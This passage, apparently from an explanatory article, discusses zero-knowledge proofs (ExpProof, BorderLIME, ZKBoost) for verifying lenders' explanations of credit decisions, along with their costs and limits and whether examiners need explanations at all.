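The second step deals with the problem of the 30 seeds, because the bank doesn't control the randomness. It works only if the applicant, or someone she trusts, supplies her number. The bank also saves time at the third step by proving that the result is very close to the best one possible instead of repeating the fitting in the proof, because such a result is easier to verify than to find.

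With the ordinary versions of LIME that Yadav and colleagues tested, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to create a proof. The proof took up 13 kilobytes, less than a small photograph, and the applicant's software needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. The researchers also tested BorderLIME, a variant that first looks for the nearest point where the decision changes and explains the model there. This helps when the model would refuse everyone similar to the applicant, because ordinary LIME then has no differing decisions to compare. The table compares one version of ordinary LIME with one version of BorderLIME.

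| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

A million refusals at 1.5 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about three servers running all year. A large lender could easily afford that, even though the servers in the experiment were powerful, with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

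The models were tiny, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. Converting the neural networks to a form the proof software could handle also lowered their accuracy by about 1%. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews similar proofs for the outputs of AI models and concludes that they still need research. It found working demonstrations for small models, but no product from any of the four vendors it examined, and says that proofs for the largest models are far too slow and expensive to sell. Credit models are much smaller, so lenders may be able to use the technique sooner.

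ExpProof also can't stop a bank from committing to a deceptive model that the bank has trained to look harmless. The proof would still pass, because the bank would have run LIME correctly on that model. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a second proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes one for XGBoost, a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees. This proof shows that the bank's secret model came from running the declared training procedure on a dataset the bank has committed to, without revealing the model or the data. That would rule out a model with hidden instructions added by hand, but it would not show that the data were fair or that the bank had chosen sensible inputs.

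A proof enforces a choice but can't show whether the choice was good. Suppose a bank finds in trial runs that gender is usually the sixth most important input, then commits to reporting only the top five. Most letters would omit gender, and the proofs would still pass. If a regulator or a panel of borrowers had chosen the settings instead, the same proofs would hold the bank to their choice.

### Whether an examiner needs explanations at all

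Bordt and colleagues question whether explanations are worth checking. An examiner must be able to submit applications and see the results even to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model. But an examiner who can do that can test the model directly and ignore the explanations, which the bank had no reason to make revealing. For example, the examiner could take 1,000 refused applications from women, change only the gender, and count how many the model now approves. If gender isn't an input, the examiner could compare refusal rates for men and women with similar finances.

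This argument about how to investigate discrimination is convincing. A thousand letters the bank selected would be much weaker evidence than a thousand tests the examiner designed. Bordt and colleagues accept that some of these tests might resemble explanation methods, but say what matters is that the examiner chooses and runs them. They don't claim that such tests can answer every legal question about a model.

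Explanations may still reduce the number of queries an examiner has to make. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that they considerably reduced the average number an audit needed, although the worst cases were much less encouraging. That could matter if a bank limits how often an examiner may query its model. But *XAudit* leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so its results are most relevant where the examiner can trust the explanations or generate them independently. An examiner who ignored the bank's letters would also fail to notice if the bank gave useful advice only to the applicants it preferred.

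Bordt and colleagues' argument is much weaker for a refused applicant. She needs a good explanation even if an examiner doesn't, because she can't submit test applications and has only one decision and one letter. If an examiner reported that the model treats men and women alike overall, she still wouldn't know whether the bank had recorded her income correctly, or whether a permanent job would have got her the loan. The examiner may also never look at her case unless the letter gives her a reason to complain.

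A bank could give each refused applicant some of the examiner's access by letting her change the details of her application on a website, perhaps 20 times, and see what the model would decide. She could try a permanent job, a higher income or a different gender without relying on the bank to suggest these changes. A limit of 20 would make the model hard to copy, though some people might use the tries to game it, and she would find only what she thought to look for. She would also need to know that the website ran the model that had refused her, which a commitment like the one in ExpProof could establish.
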